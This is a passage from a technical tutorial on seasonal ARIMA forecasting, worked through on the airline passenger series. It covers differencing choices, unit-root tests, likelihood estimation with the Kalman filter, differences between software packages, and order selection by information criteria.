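Annual growth was therefore about one percentage point lower in December than in November. The same steps give the other months of 1960:

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal difference | 0.147 | 0.134 | 0.032 | 0.152 | 0.117 | 0.125 | 0.127 | 0.081 | 0.093 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.065 |
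| Double difference | −0.037 | −0.013 | −0.102 | 0.120 | −0.035 | 0.009 | 0.001 | −0.046 | 0.012 | 0.032 | −0.050 | −0.010 |

The two largest values, in March and April, probably reflect Easter, which fell on 29 March in 1959 and 17 April in 1960. Differencing can't remove the effect of a holiday that moves between months, so the model needs a separate regressor for it.

The seasonal difference removes the first 12 observations because 1949 has no earlier year for comparison, and the ordinary difference removes one more. This leaves 131 of the 144 observations, starting in February 1950. The loss is small here, but a shop with three years of monthly sales would lose more than a third of its data. According to CRAN's change log, since version 8.16 the forecast package's automatic ARIMA procedure takes no seasonal difference when a series covers two cycles or less.

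The seasonal and ordinary differences can be taken in either order with the same result, but *ARIMA models* recommends starting with the seasonal difference if the seasonal pattern is strong. Sometimes the annual changes are already stationary, and the analyst can stop there. An ordinary difference taken first would leave the seasonality in place.

For the airline series, the seasonal difference removes the trend and the summer peak, but it is less clear whether the ordinary difference is also needed. Growth in annual traffic ranged from 3.4 per cent in 1958 to 21.8 per cent in 1951. If growth always returns to a fixed average, the annual changes are stationary and need only a constant, but if it drifts, they need the ordinary difference too. Eleven years of growth rates are too few to tell by eye which is happening.

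### Unit-root tests and their null hypotheses

A unit-root test rejects its null hypothesis only when the data contradict it strongly. The null is a unit root in some tests and the absence of one in others, so a significant result can favor differencing or count against it, depending on the test.

| Test | Null hypothesis | A significant result favours |
|---|---|---|
| KPSS | No unit root | An ordinary difference |
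| Dickey-Fuller | A unit root | No ordinary difference |
| Canova-Hansen | A stable seasonal pattern | A seasonal difference |
| HEGY | Seasonal unit roots | No seasonal difference |
| OCSB | A seasonal unit root | No seasonal difference |

The KPSS test uses the running total of a series' deviations from its mean. In a stationary series, highs and lows soon offset each other and the total stays small. A random walk spends long spells on one side of its mean, so the total grows large. *ARIMA models* applies the test to Google's daily share price in 2015. The statistic is 3.56, far above the 1 per cent critical value of 0.739, so the price series needs differencing. The statistic for the daily changes is only 0.099, so one difference is enough.

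The Dickey-Fuller test regresses each change in the series on the previous level. In an AR(1) model, the coefficient on that level is φ − 1. If φ is 0.6, the coefficient is −0.4, and a high level tends to precede a fall. With a unit root, φ is 1, so the coefficient is zero and the level does not affect the next change. The augmented version adds past changes to the regression to allow for other autocorrelation.

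Seasonal tests are more complicated because a seasonal difference removes several unit roots at once. Besides the ordinary unit root, 1 − B^12 has eleven others, which correspond to repeating patterns within the year. The HEGY test, designed for quarterly data, checks such roots separately, and Franses extended it to monthly data. The OCSB test instead applies the Dickey-Fuller idea at a lag of one year, measuring whether monthly changes revert towards a fixed level from one year to the next. The formula in Hyndman and colleagues' package code gives a critical value of about −1.80 for monthly data, and the package takes a seasonal difference unless the test statistic is lower.

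The Canova-Hansen test starts from the opposite assumption, that the seasonal pattern is fixed. It fits a fixed pattern and checks whether the seasonality has changed over the years by more than would be expected by chance.

Hyndman and Khandakar prefer tests whose null is the absence of a unit root. A few years of monthly data rarely provide strong evidence against any null, so tests often fail to reject it. In doubtful cases, a Dickey-Fuller test therefore leads to differencing, while a KPSS test does not. They prefer not to difference in such cases because they believe that unnecessary differencing harms forecasts and widens prediction intervals. Their procedure chooses D first and then applies the KPSS test to the seasonally differenced data, or to the original data if D is 0. As long as the result is significant, it takes an ordinary difference and tests again, up to a maximum of two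 ordinary differences.

### Choosing the seasonal difference by strength

The forecast package has moved away from favoring fewer seasonal differences. Its original default, the Canova-Hansen test, fit that preference but chose D = 0 too often. In 2011 the package switched to the OCSB test, even though that test's null hypothesis is a seasonal unit root. R-bloggers reports that OCSB produced better forecasts in extensive trials. Hyndman (2018) later dropped OCSB as the default too, explaining in *forecast v8.3 now on CRAN* that neither test was designed for this purpose.

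The current default measures how strong the seasonal pattern is. A decomposition method called STL first splits the series into a trend, a seasonal component S and a remainder R. The strength of seasonality is

F = max{0, 1 − Var(R)/Var(S + R)}

The package takes one seasonal difference if F exceeds 0.64, which happens when the remainder has less than 36 per cent of the variance left after removing the trend. If S has a standard deviation of 8 fans and R one of 6, and the two are uncorrelated, F is 1 − 36/100 = 0.64, exactly on the threshold. For the electrical equipment orders in *ARIMA models*, F is 0.91 before seasonal adjustment and 0.03 after it.

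Hyndman chose 0.64 because it gave the most accurate forecasts on the 3,003 business and economic series of the M3 competition. The package's help page also mentions the later M4 competition. But the rule measures the size of the seasonal pattern, not whether the pattern drifts. Fan sales that followed an identical pattern every year would have a strength near 1, so the package would take a seasonal difference even though fixed dummy variables would suit them better.

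The rule probably works anyway partly because the automatic procedure doesn't consider dummy variables. If D is 0, the seasonal pattern in its forecasts fades, which is a serious error when the pattern is strong. An unneeded seasonal difference does less harm if a seasonal MA term can offset it. An analyst who builds the model by hand can include the dummies, and should then give more weight to evidence of whether the pattern drifts.

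### Signs of too many differences

White noise is the simplest case of a series that needs no difference. If y(t) = μ + ε(t), where the shocks have variance σ², one ordinary difference gives

w(t) = ε(t) − ε(t−1)

The variance of w is σ² + σ² = 2σ², twice that of the original series. Since w is an MA(1) with θ = −1, its lag-1 autocorrelation is θ/(1 + θ²) = −0.5. *ARIMA models* gives the covariance as zero at every lag, which is wrong at lag 1.

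Taking a seasonal difference of white noise at lag 12 doubles the variance and produces an autocorrelation of −0.5 at that lag. Taking both a first and a seasonal difference multiplies the variance by four and produces autocorrelations of −0.5 at lags 1 and 12.

When θ is −1, the MA root lies on the unit circle and the model is not invertible. The signs of too much differencing are a variance that rises after differencing, an autocorrelation near −0.5 at lag 1 or 12, or an estimated MA coefficient close to −1. The airline model's autocorrelations at these lags are −0.34 and −0.43, so neither reaches −0.5, although the seasonal one is fairly close.

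A well-estimated MA term undoes most of the harm that the extra difference does to point forecasts. Without an MA term, the model forecasts white noise by repeating the last value. Its error variance is 2σ², compared with σ² for the historical mean, so a typical error is 41 per cent larger. With θ at −0.9, the forecast averages many past values and the error variance is only about 5 per cent above the minimum.

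The damage to prediction intervals can be greater. A model with no MA term treats every shock as permanent and adds 2σ² to the forecast variance for each month ahead. At 12 months the variance is 24σ², which makes the interval almost five times as wide as it should be. A retailer that used this interval to set its safety stock would hold far too much stock.

### Signs of too few differences

The main sign of a missing difference is an ACF that declines very slowly. In a random walk, the sample autocorrelations stay high over many lags because nearby values share almost all their past shocks. If a seasonal difference is missing, the slow decline appears at lags 12, 24 and 36. A model fitted without the needed difference often has an AR coefficient just below 1.

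Even a coefficient that looks close to 1 can distort a forecast. Suppose sales follow a random walk, have averaged 100 units over the past six years, and now stand at 150. The best forecast for every future month is 150. Estimates of φ from short random walks tend to fall below 1, and an estimate of 0.93 would be unsurprising. With that value and a mean of 100, the forecast 12 months ahead is

100 + 0.93^12 × 50 = 121

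The model predicts a large decline, although recent sales show no sign of one. Next month's forecast of 146.5 has a much smaller error, so the analyst may miss the mistake when checking forecasts one month ahead. The prediction intervals also stop widening as the horizon grows, but they should keep widening without limit.

### The cost of the wrong choice

Diebold and Kilian's *Unit Root Tests Are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models* supports testing before differencing. It compares three strategies for forecasting an AR(1) series with a trend: always difference, never difference, or use a unit-root test to decide. Testing routinely gave more accurate forecasts than always differencing. Because the process is non-seasonal, the result supports testing for d more directly than for D.

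Smith and Yadav (1994) studied fractionally integrated series, which fall between stationarity and a unit root. Shocks to such a series fade so slowly that it can look like a random walk. Its order of differencing d is a fraction, so taking a whole difference over-differences it. Hyndman and Khandakar cite the study as evidence that over-differencing harms forecasts.

The potential loss depends heavily on the true d. The table shows the variance of next month's forecast error when the forecaster takes a whole difference and adds no AR or MA terms.

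| True d | Error variance compared with the best forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 | +100% |
| 0.4 | +38% |
| 0.8 | +5% |
| 1 | No loss |

Fitting good AR and MA terms would recover part of the loss, so these figures are upper limits for a forecaster who does so. An extra difference adds little forecast error when the series is nearly a random walk, but much more when it is nearly white noise.

Franses examined the seasonal difference on real data, including the airline series. Using the first nine years, his test rejected the seasonal unit roots. The joint statistic for ten of the eleven was 15.3, against a 5 per cent critical value of 4.45, and a separate test rejected the eleventh. It did not reject the ordinary unit root. He concluded that the series needed one ordinary difference and seasonal dummies, in place of the two differences in the airline model. He then forecast the last three years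 of each series with both models:

| Series | Mean absolute error, both differences | Mean absolute error, one difference and dummies |
|---|---|---|
| Airline passengers | 0.074 | 0.067 |
| Dutch industrial production | 0.044 | 0.033 |
| Dutch car registrations | 0.221 | 0.124 |

The errors are in logarithms, so an error of 0.074 is roughly 7 per cent. The dummies did better each time, but only slightly for the airline series, and Franses did not find that difference striking.

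He began by noting that all 36 of the airline model's forecasts were too high, which he took as a sign of misspecification. But the model with dummies also forecast too high in 32 of the 36 months. Traffic growth slowed from 12.2 per cent in 1957 to 3.4 per cent in 1958, just after the forecasts began, and neither model included any information about the slowdown. Forecasts made from a single date tend to miss in the same direction, so 36 of them provide much weaker evidence than 36 separate trials would.

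The estimates aren't clear evidence of a fixed seasonal pattern in the airline series either. When Franses fitted the doubly differenced model to the nine years, the MA coefficient at lag 12 was −0.715, some way from the −1 that a fixed pattern implies. Taking both differences is still reasonable for the airline series, and the worked example does so. The car registrations give a stronger reason not to take both routinely.

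The econometrician David Hendry (1997) defends extra differencing for another reason, which is that it helps forecasts recover from a level shift, a sudden and lasting change in the average of a series. Suppose a shop's sales follow an AR(1) with a mean of 100 and φ of 0.6, and a competitor opens nearby and cuts the average to 80. Until someone re-estimates the mean, the model keeps pulling its forecasts back towards 100. With sales at 80, it forecasts 88 for next month and about 96 for three months ahead. A random walk also misses the shift when it happens, but then forecasts 80 for both months.

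This protection makes the random walk less accurate in quiet periods. If the mean stays at 100, its error variance for next month is 25 per cent higher than the AR(1)'s. With a shock standard deviation of 5 units, the mean squared error is 31.25 for the random walk and 25 for the AR(1). After the shift, the AR(1)'s bias of 8 units raises its mean squared error to 89. The random walk therefore has the lower average error if the AR(1) uses an outdated mean in more than about one month in ten. A business that often gains or loses large customers could easily exceed that share, while one with steady demand probably would not.

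### Why AIC cannot choose the number of differences

AIC can't be used to choose between models with different values of d or D. AIC, the uncorrected form of AICc, is minus twice the log-likelihood plus twice the number of parameters. The likelihood measures how probable the fitted data are under the model, and differencing changes those data. For example, the standard airline model is fitted to 131 month-to-month changes in annual growth, whereas a version without differencing would be fitted to 144 logged passenger numbers.

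Differencing loses observations, and that alone can determine which model has the lower AIC. If the shocks are normal with a standard deviation of 0.0367, Stata's estimate for the airline model, each observation adds about 1.89 to the log-likelihood on average. Losing 13 observations then raises AIC by about 49, even if the forecasts are just as good. If the analyst instead models passengers in thousands and the shocks have a standard deviation of 10, each observation subtracts about 3.72 on average, so losing 13 lowers AIC by about 97. The preferred number of differences could therefore depend on the units. For a similar reason, the AIC of a model for logged data isn't directly comparable with that of a model for the original figures.

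Software can define the likelihood for the undifferenced series by treating the values before the start of the data as unknown, with a mean of zero and a very large variance, as R's standard ARIMA function does. Hyndman and Khandakar found that choosing d and D by the resulting AIC tends to produce too many differences, so they use separate tests.

Forecast errors on held-out data don't have this problem, because every model predicts the same observations in the same units. When the tests disagree, or the seasonal strength is close to 0.64, the analyst can fit models with and without the difference and compare their forecasts.

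## Estimating the coefficients

Differencing the logged airline series leaves 131 double differences, written w(t). To fit the airline model to them, the analyst has to estimate θ, Θ and the variance of the shocks.

### Why ordinary regression does not work

A model with only AR terms needs nothing more than ordinary regression. For an AR(1), the analyst regresses each month's value on the previous month's, and the slope estimates φ. An MA term multiplies a past shock, which is not in the data, and nobody can work out the shocks without first knowing the coefficients. In an MA(1) with a mean of zero and no shock before the first month, the shocks are

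ε(1) = w(1)

ε(2) = w(2) − θw(1)

ε(3) = w(3) − θw(2) + θ²w(1)

The power of θ rises by one each month, so no simple formula gives the best value, and software has to search for it. The software tries a set of coefficients, recalculates the shocks, scores the fit, and moves to coefficients that score better.

### Conditional sum of squares

The simplest score is the conditional sum of squares (CSS), which adds up the squared shocks after setting every shock before the start of the data to zero. For the airline model, the shocks come from rearranging the model equation:

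ε(t) = w(t) − θε(t−1) − Θε(t−12) − θΘε(t−13)

Suppose the first trial uses θ = −0.4 and Θ = −0.56. The equation becomes

ε(t) = w(t) + 0.4ε(t−1) + 0.56ε(t−12) − 0.224ε(t−13)

The first double difference is for February 1950, and the 13 shocks before it are all set to zero. The calculation then runs forward one month at a time:

| Month | w(t) | From last month's shock | From last year's shocks | ε(t) |
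|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 1950 | 0.0392 | 0 | 0 | 0.0392 |
| Mar 1950 | 0.0004 | 0.0157 | 0 | 0.0160 |
| Apr 1950 | −0.0205 | 0.0064 | 0 | −0.0141 |
| … | | | | |
| Feb 1951 | −0.0574 | 0.0350 | 0.0219 | −0.0005 |

Squaring and adding all 131 shocks gives 0.182. Other trial values do worse:

| θ | Θ | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.273 |
| −0.4 | 0 | 0.240 |
| −0.4 | −0.56 | 0.182 |
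| −0.4 | −0.9 | 0.259 |

CSS is fast, but the zeros at the start are arbitrary. If the true shock in January 1950 was 0.05, the February shock should have been 0.059 instead of 0.039. The seasonal term makes such errors fade slowly. *ARIMA Modelling of Time Series*, the manual page for R's standard fitting function, describes CSS as mainly for teaching. One of its examples fits the airline model's form to monthly accidental deaths in the United States, and a comment there recommends the full likelihood because the series covers so few years.

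CSS estimates also depend on the direction of time. The R example on RDocumentation fits the airline model to the passenger series forwards and backwards. Exact maximum likelihood gives the same coefficients both times, because the autocorrelations are the same in either direction, but CSS gives different ones.

### Exact maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood chooses the coefficients that make the observed data most probable, assuming normally distributed shocks. It treats the shocks before the start of the data as unknown random values with the same variance σ² as the rest.

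For each month, the model predicts w(t) from the earlier double differences. The prediction error is v(t), and its variance is σ²r(t). The ratio r(t) would be 1 if the past shocks were known exactly, and it is larger when they are uncertain. The log-likelihood is

ln L = −½ Σ { ln[2πσ²r(t)] + v(t)²/[σ²r(t)] }

The first term in the braces penalises coefficients that make the predictions uncertain, and the second penalises errors that are large relative to their expected size. Without the first term, raising σ² would always improve the score.

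With the trial coefficients above, r(t) is (1 + 0.4²)(1 + 0.56²) = 1.52 in the first month. It is about 1.31 for most of the first year and about 1.07 in the second, then approaches 1. Errors from the first year therefore get roughly a quarter less weight than later ones, whereas CSS gives them full weight. The two methods nearly agree on a long series because the first year is a small part of the data.

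The likelihood can also be written with the full covariance matrix of the data, which is 131 by 131 here. EViews' *Estimation Method Details* notes that inverting this matrix is impractical for long series. The Kalman filter computes the same likelihood by processing one observation at a time.

### One cycle of the Kalman filter

The filter keeps a short list of numbers, called the state, that holds everything the past implies about future values. In the airline model, the first element is this month's double difference. The second is the part of next month's double difference that shocks up to this month have already determined, θε(t) + Θε(t−11) + θΘε(t−12). The third is the same part for the month after, and so on up to 13 months ahead, which makes 14 elements.

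Let a be the estimate of the state and P the covariance matrix of its errors. The matrix T moves each element up one place as a month passes. The vector R contains the weights of a new shock on each element: 1, θ, ten zeros, Θ and θΘ. The row vector Z picks out the first element. Each month has four steps:

1. **Predict.** Move the state forward and add the uncertainty from the new shock: a* = Ta and P* = TPT′ + σ²RR′.
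2. **Compare.** Find the prediction error and its variance: v = w(t) − Za* and F = ZP*Z′, which equals σ²r(t).
3. **Score.** Add −½[ln(2πF) + v²/F] to the log-likelihood.
4. **Correct.** Compute the gain K = P*Z′/F, which sets how far each element moves in response to the error. Then a = a* + Kv and P = P* − KZP*.

There are no data before February 1950, so the prediction for that month is zero and v is 0.0392. CSS treats all of this as February's shock and predicts −0.4 × 0.0392 = −0.0157 for March. The filter accounts for the fact that part of it may have come from earlier, unseen shocks, so it multiplies 0.0392 by the lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.345 instead and predicts −0.0135. March's error is 0.0139 with the filter and 0.0160 with CSS.

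If a month is missing, the filter makes the prediction and skips the other three steps, so R's maximum likelihood routine can handle gaps exactly, without interpolation.

### The cost of a long season

For any SARIMA model, the state has max(p + mP, q + mQ + 1) elements, as long as the analyst differences the data first. Some programs put the differencing inside the state, which adds mD + d more. The table gives the sizes for a model with the airline model's orders:

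| Data | m | Elements, data already differenced | Elements, differencing inside | Entries in P, differencing inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 12 | 14 | 27 | 729 |
| Weekly | 52 | 54 | 107 | 11,449 |
| Daily, yearly pattern | 365 | 367 | 733 | 537,289 |

The daily model's matrix has about 740 times as many entries as the monthly model's, and multiplying two full matrices takes about 20,000 times as many operations at the daily size as at the monthly size. Efficient software avoids much of this work because T is mostly zeros. But daily data also have about 30 times as many observations per year, and the filter processes all of them for every trial set of coefficients.

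Fitting the monthly airline model takes very little computation. SAS's *The X12 Procedure* reports that its search took six iterations and 19 likelihood evaluations. Automatic selection repeats this work for each candidate model, so forecasters usually represent a yearly pattern in daily data some other way.

### The airline estimates

The table lists several documented fits of the airline model to the logged series, with standard errors in brackets. SAS prints MA coefficients with the opposite sign, so their signs are reversed here.

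| Fit | Method | θ | Θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS, ARIMA procedure | Exact likelihood | −0.402 (0.080) | −0.557 (0.084) |
| SAS, X12 procedure | Exact likelihood | −0.402 (0.079) | −0.557 (0.076) |
| Stoffer, in R | Exact likelihood | −0.402 (0.090) | −0.557 (0.073) |
| SAS's *The ARIMA Procedure* (1999) | Unconditional least squares | −0.396 (0.081) | −0.613 (0.080) |

The three exact-likelihood fits agree to three decimal places. Unconditional least squares gives a different Θ because it minimises the sum of v(t)²/r(t) and leaves out the first term of the log-likelihood. Its sum is slightly smaller than that for maximum likelihood, at 0.1758 against 0.1766, but its log-likelihood is also slightly lower, at 244.38 against 244.70, so the two estimates fit the data almost equally well.

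The standard errors differ more between programs than the exact-likelihood coefficients do. Programs calculate them from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak, using different approximations. For Θ, they range from 0.073 in R to 0.096 in Stata. The R Project warns that R's standard errors may be only a rough guide.

The coefficients imply that the model adjusts the level by 60 per cent of each month's forecast error and the seasonal pattern by 44 per cent a year. Both rates are fairly fast. A planner who believes that the summer peak hardly changes from year to year should look for a cause of the high seasonal rate, such as a holiday that moves between months.

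The estimated standard deviation of the shocks is 0.037 on the log scale, so a typical one-month forecast misses by about 3.7 per cent. That is about 18,000 passengers at the average traffic of 1960. Using base-10 logarithms would give the same θ and Θ but a standard deviation of 0.016.

### When estimation goes wrong

The airline model is easy to fit because it has two coefficients and the series has 12 years of data. Larger models and shorter series cause several problems, and the software doesn't always give a warning.

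If an AR factor and an MA factor are almost equal, they nearly cancel, and very different coefficients fit the data almost equally well. *Likelihood Based Inference for ARMA Models* (Wheeler and Ionides, 2023) gives an example using the level of Lake Michigan-Huron on the first day of each year from 1860 to 2014. The model with the lowest AIC was an ARMA(2,1) with φ1 = −0.053, φ2 = 0.791 and θ = 1.000. Its AR polynomial factors into (1 − 0.863B)(1 + 0.916B), and the second factor is close to the MA factor, 1 + B. Cancelling them leaves an AR(1) with a coefficient of about 0.86.

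The printed standard error of θ, 0.024, was misleadingly small as evidence for the MA term. It reflects the curvature of the likelihood at its peak, which was sharp but had a long, fairly flat slope beside it. A 95 per cent interval based on the whole curve included zero. Wheeler and Ionides also simulated 1,000 series from an AR(1) and fitted the larger model to each. Many of the estimates of θ were close to 1, although the simulated series had no MA term.

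**Estimates at the boundary.** MA estimates tend to pile up at exactly 1 or −1, where the MA root has an absolute value of one. This happens because θ and 1/θ give the same likelihood, which makes the likelihood flat at 1 and −1. In a short series, one of those flat points is often the peak. According to *Faster ARMA maximum likelihood estimation* (2016), a root on the boundary usually indicates over-differencing. With only a few years of data, though, an estimate of Θ = −1 may mean that the series is too short to show how fast the seasonal pattern drifts. SAS warns that standard errors at the boundary may be inaccurate, so they can't show which explanation is right.

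The likelihood can have more than one peak, and a search that starts near a lower peak may stop there. Wheeler and Ionides simulated 36,000 non-seasonal series, fitted a model with the correct orders to each, and then repeated the search from random starting points. They found a higher likelihood in at least 20.8 per cent of cases. With three AR terms, three MA terms and 50 observations, the figure was 55.1 per cent.

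These figures don't carry over directly to seasonal models with few coefficients, and a higher likelihood doesn't guarantee better forecasts. The median gain was 0.66 log-likelihood units, which is too small to matter for many forecasts but large enough to change which model wins a close comparison on AICc, the score that most automatic procedures use. A larger model can never fit worse than a smaller one nested inside it, so an apparent drop in likelihood is a useful warning sign. In the lake example, adding a third AR term to a model with two AR and two MA terms appeared to lower the log-likelihood by about 1. Restarting the search removed the contradiction but didn't change the model chosen. Restarts are quick for short series, averaging 0.6 seconds per fit in the simulations.

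A search may fail to converge, reaching its iteration limit before it finds a peak. According to SAS, this is most likely when the starting values are far from the best ones. The calculation can also break down because there is too little information in the data to estimate all the parameters, in which case SAS suggests removing some or using a longer series. Different starting values are worth trying first. If the results still vary, the model probably has too many terms.

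**Outliers.** Squaring the errors gives unusual months a large influence on the estimates. In the CSS calculation above, March and April 1960, when Easter moved, account for 9 per cent of the sum of squares, although they are only two of the 131 months.

A data error can do much more damage. Suppose a clerk had entered July 1955 as 634 instead of 364. After double differencing, the lag-1 autocorrelation would change from −0.34 to −0.48, and the matching θ would be about −0.74. The model would then move its level by 26 per cent of each surprise instead of 60 per cent, so one typing error would make every later forecast slow to respond. Analysts should correct such errors before fitting. For a one-off event, such as a strike, they can add a dummy variable for the affected month.

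### Why programs give different numbers

Forecasters often use R's *arima* function, the SARIMAX class in Python's statsmodels, and Nixtla's Python library StatsForecast. All three are free and can maximise the exact likelihood, but their defaults differ.

| | R *arima* | statsmodels SARIMAX | StatsForecast ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final fit | Exact likelihood | Exact likelihood | Exact likelihood in the main class, CSS in the low-level functions |
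| Starting values | CSS estimates | Two-stage regression | CSS estimates |
| Differencing | Inside the state | Inside the state | Inside the state |
| Non-invertible MA terms | Converted after the search | Excluded during the search | Depends on the settings |

Statsmodels calculates starting values by regression, without a search. According to Fulton's *Source code for statsmodels.tsa.statespace.sarimax*, the program first fits a long autoregression and uses its residuals in place of the shocks. It then regresses the data on those residuals, and repeats the process at seasonal lags. For the airline model, the seasonal regressions use up 36 observations of the doubly differenced series, so a monthly series of about four years or less is too short. In that case, the program warns the user and starts the seasonal coefficient at zero. If the likelihood has several peaks, different starting values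 can lead to different estimates.

When the differencing is inside the state, the programs give the unknown values before the first observation a diffuse prior, which has a very large variance, and leave the first few observations out of the likelihood. For the airline model they leave out 13, the same number that ordinary differencing removes. The large variance only approximates complete ignorance, so the results can still differ slightly from those obtained by differencing the data first. Fulton notes that matching Stata's results requires an option that differences the data first.

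The diffuse prior also distorts the first residuals that statsmodels reports. *ARIMA(1,1,1) model doesn't seem to discard non-differentiated values after differentiation* (enriicoo, 2024) pointed out the effect, and a reply explained that the first forecast is zero. For the logged airline series, the first residual would therefore be 4.72, compared with a typical residual of 0.037. That value alone would raise the root-mean-square residual over 144 months to about 0.39, so the analyst should drop the first 13 residuals before judging the fit.

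StatsForecast's default estimation method depends on how the user calls it. According to Nixtla's *Models*, the ARIMA class uses CSS by default to find starting values and then maximum likelihood. The low-level functions default to CSS alone, with a limit of 100 iterations, according to Nixtla's *module statsforecast.arima*.

To save time during automatic selection, a program can compare candidate models using CSS and apply maximum likelihood only to the one it selects. R's automatic procedure does this by default when a series has more than 150 values or a seasonal period above 12, while StatsForecast's automatic class does not. The airline series, with 144 monthly values, falls just below R's length limit. R uses CSS this way for weekly data of any length because their seasonal period is about 52.

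Some apparent disagreements arise only because programs define the constant differently, as statsmodels' *SARIMAX and ARIMA* shows for two classes in the same package. When two programs disagree, the analyst should first check the signs and the definition of the constant, then the fitting method, and only then compare log-likelihoods, which are comparable only if both programs compute them from the same observations.

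### How much history the model needs

Differencing a series of n values leaves n − mD − d values. Two years of monthly data give 24 values, of which 12 remain after the seasonal difference and 11 after both differences. Those 11 values can't identify Θ at all, even though the model has only two coefficients and a variance to estimate.

Θ describes how values 12 months apart are related, but the 11 double differences span only 11 months. In the CSS calculation, every shock from a year earlier is one of the starting zeros, so Θ drops out of the sum of squares. In the exact likelihood, Θ appears only in the product σ²(1 + Θ²), so a larger Θ with a smaller σ² fits exactly as well. Any estimate the software prints therefore depends on where its search began. The same problem occurs with weekly or daily data that cover only two seasonal cycles.

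Adding years of data improves the estimate of Θ slowly. The table uses the large-sample standard error of Θ, √[(1 − Θ²)/n], where n is the number of double differences and Θ is −0.56. This formula understates the error for short series.

| Monthly values | After both differences | Pairs 12 months apart | 95% range for the seasonal updating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 11 | 0 | Not identified |
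| 36 | 23 | 11 | 10% to 78% |
| 48 | 35 | 23 | 17% to 71% |
| 60 | 47 | 35 | 20% to 68% |
| 144 | 131 | 119 | 30% to 58% |

With three years of data, an analyst can barely tell a nearly fixed seasonal pattern from one that mostly copies last year. According to its source code, R stops for lack of data only when no usable observation is left, so it will fit the airline model even to 14 months of data.

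A model can have the right form for a series and still be impossible to estimate from the available data. Even if a shop's fan sales follow the airline model, two years of records are too few to estimate Θ, which determines how quickly the seasonal pattern changes. The shop could set Θ to a value estimated from similar products with longer histories, and estimate only θ and the variance. R has an option for fixing chosen coefficients in this way. The shop could also use the seasonal naive forecast, which has no coefficients to estimate.

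## Choosing the orders and checking the residuals

The airline series takes one difference of each kind, so d and D are both 1. The analyst still has to choose p, q, P and Q. Box and Jenkins chose them from plots of the autocorrelations, while most software now fits many candidate models and keeps the one with the best score.

### Reading the autocorrelations by hand

Analysts read the ACF alongside the partial autocorrelation function. The partial autocorrelation at lag k is the correlation between values k months apart after removing whatever the months in between explain. In an AR(1), this month resembles the month before last only because both resemble last month, so the partial autocorrelation at lag 2 is zero. An MA(1) has the opposite pattern:

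| Model | ACF at lags 1, 2, 3 | Partial ACF at lags 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AR(1), φ = 0.6 | 0.60, 0.36, 0.22 | 0.60, 0, 0 |
| MA(1), θ = 0.6 | 0.44, 0, 0 | 0.44, −0.24, 0.14 |

With p AR terms, the partial ACF drops to zero after lag p and the ACF shrinks gradually. With q MA terms, the ACF drops to zero after lag q and the partial ACF shrinks gradually. If both shrink gradually, the model probably needs both AR and MA terms. Stoffer gives the same rules for seasonal terms, applied only to multiples of the seasonal period. For monthly data, one seasonal MA term produces an ACF spike at lag 12 and none at lag 24, while the partial ACF shrinks gradually over lags 12, 24 and 36.

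Penn State applies these rules to 600 months of flow in the Colorado River. After a seasonal difference, the partial ACF has a clear spike at lag 1 and the ACF fades over the early lags, which suggests one AR term. The ACF also has a cluster of negative spikes around lag 12 and little after that, while the partial ACF fades over the seasonal lags, which suggests one seasonal MA term. The candidate is therefore SARIMA(1,0,0)(0,1,1)12. Quarterly data are harder to read because only three lags come before the first seasonal one.

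The lags next to the seasonal one help show whether the MA factors multiply. According to SAS's *Forecasting a Seasonal ARMA Process*, a multiplicative model has small spikes at both lag 11 and lag 13, while an additive one typically has a small spike only at lag 11.

These are the main values for the logged airline series after both differences:

| Lag | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
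| ACF | −0.34 | 0.11 | −0.20 | 0.02 | 0.06 | −0.39 | 0.15 | −0.02 |
| Partial ACF | −0.34 | −0.01 | −0.19 | −0.13 | 0.05 | −0.34 | −0.11 | −0.07 |

If the series were white noise, about 95 per cent of its autocorrelations would lie within ±1.96/√n, or ±0.17 for 131 observations. The largest spikes are at lags 1 and 12, and the autocorrelations at lags 2 and 24 are small. Analysts usually read this pattern as one MA term and one seasonal MA term, which is the airline model. Lag 3 is slightly outside the band, but about one in 24 lags would be outside by chance.

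The partial ACF is also small at lags 2 and 24, as it would be with AR terms. An AR(1) with φ = −0.34 implies an autocorrelation of 0.12 at lag 2, close to the actual 0.11. The plots therefore suggest one term at lag 1 and one at lag 12, but they don't show clearly whether these should be AR or MA.

### Scoring the candidates

Information criteria settle such questions by comparing fit with the number of parameters. Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021), in *Wielding Occam's razor*, give the three in common use:

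AIC = −2 ln L + 2k

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

BIC = AIC + k(ln n − 2)

L is the maximised likelihood, k is the number of estimated parameters (including the variance of the shocks), and n is the number of observations after differencing. Lower scores are better, and only differences between scores matter, so a negative score has no special meaning.

The table compares the airline model with a version that has an extra AR term. *Time Series Analysis and Forecasting of Air Passengers* reports the same AIC and BIC for the airline model.

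| Model | k | ln L | AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMA(0,1,1)(0,1,1)12 | 3 | 244.70 | −483.40 | −483.21 | −474.77 |
| SARIMA(1,1,1)(0,1,1)12 | 4 | 244.95 | −481.90 | −481.58 | −470.40 |

The extra term raises the log-likelihood by 0.25, which lowers AIC by 0.50, but the extra parameter adds 2. AIC therefore rises by 1.50 overall, which favours the simpler model. BIC favours it more strongly because each parameter adds ln 131, or 4.88.

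AICc differs from AIC mainly in short series. Three years of monthly data leave 23 observations after both differences. Going from three parameters to six then adds 10.0 to the penalty under AICc, compared with 6 under AIC. The forecast package switched its default from AIC to AICc in version 3.17, according to CRAN. In long series, choosing by AIC or AICc amounts to choosing the model with the smallest squared error when forecasting one month ahead. BIC has no such link to forecasting, but Petropoulos and colleagues reached very similar conclusions with all three criteria.

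The scores can also choose between the AR and MA readings of the plots. The four combinations have the same number of parameters, so the comparison depends only on fit:

| Term at lag 1 | Term at lag 12 | AICc |
|---|---|---|
| MA | MA | −483.2 |
| AR | MA | −481.3 |
| MA | AR | −477.2 |
| AR | AR | −474.6 |

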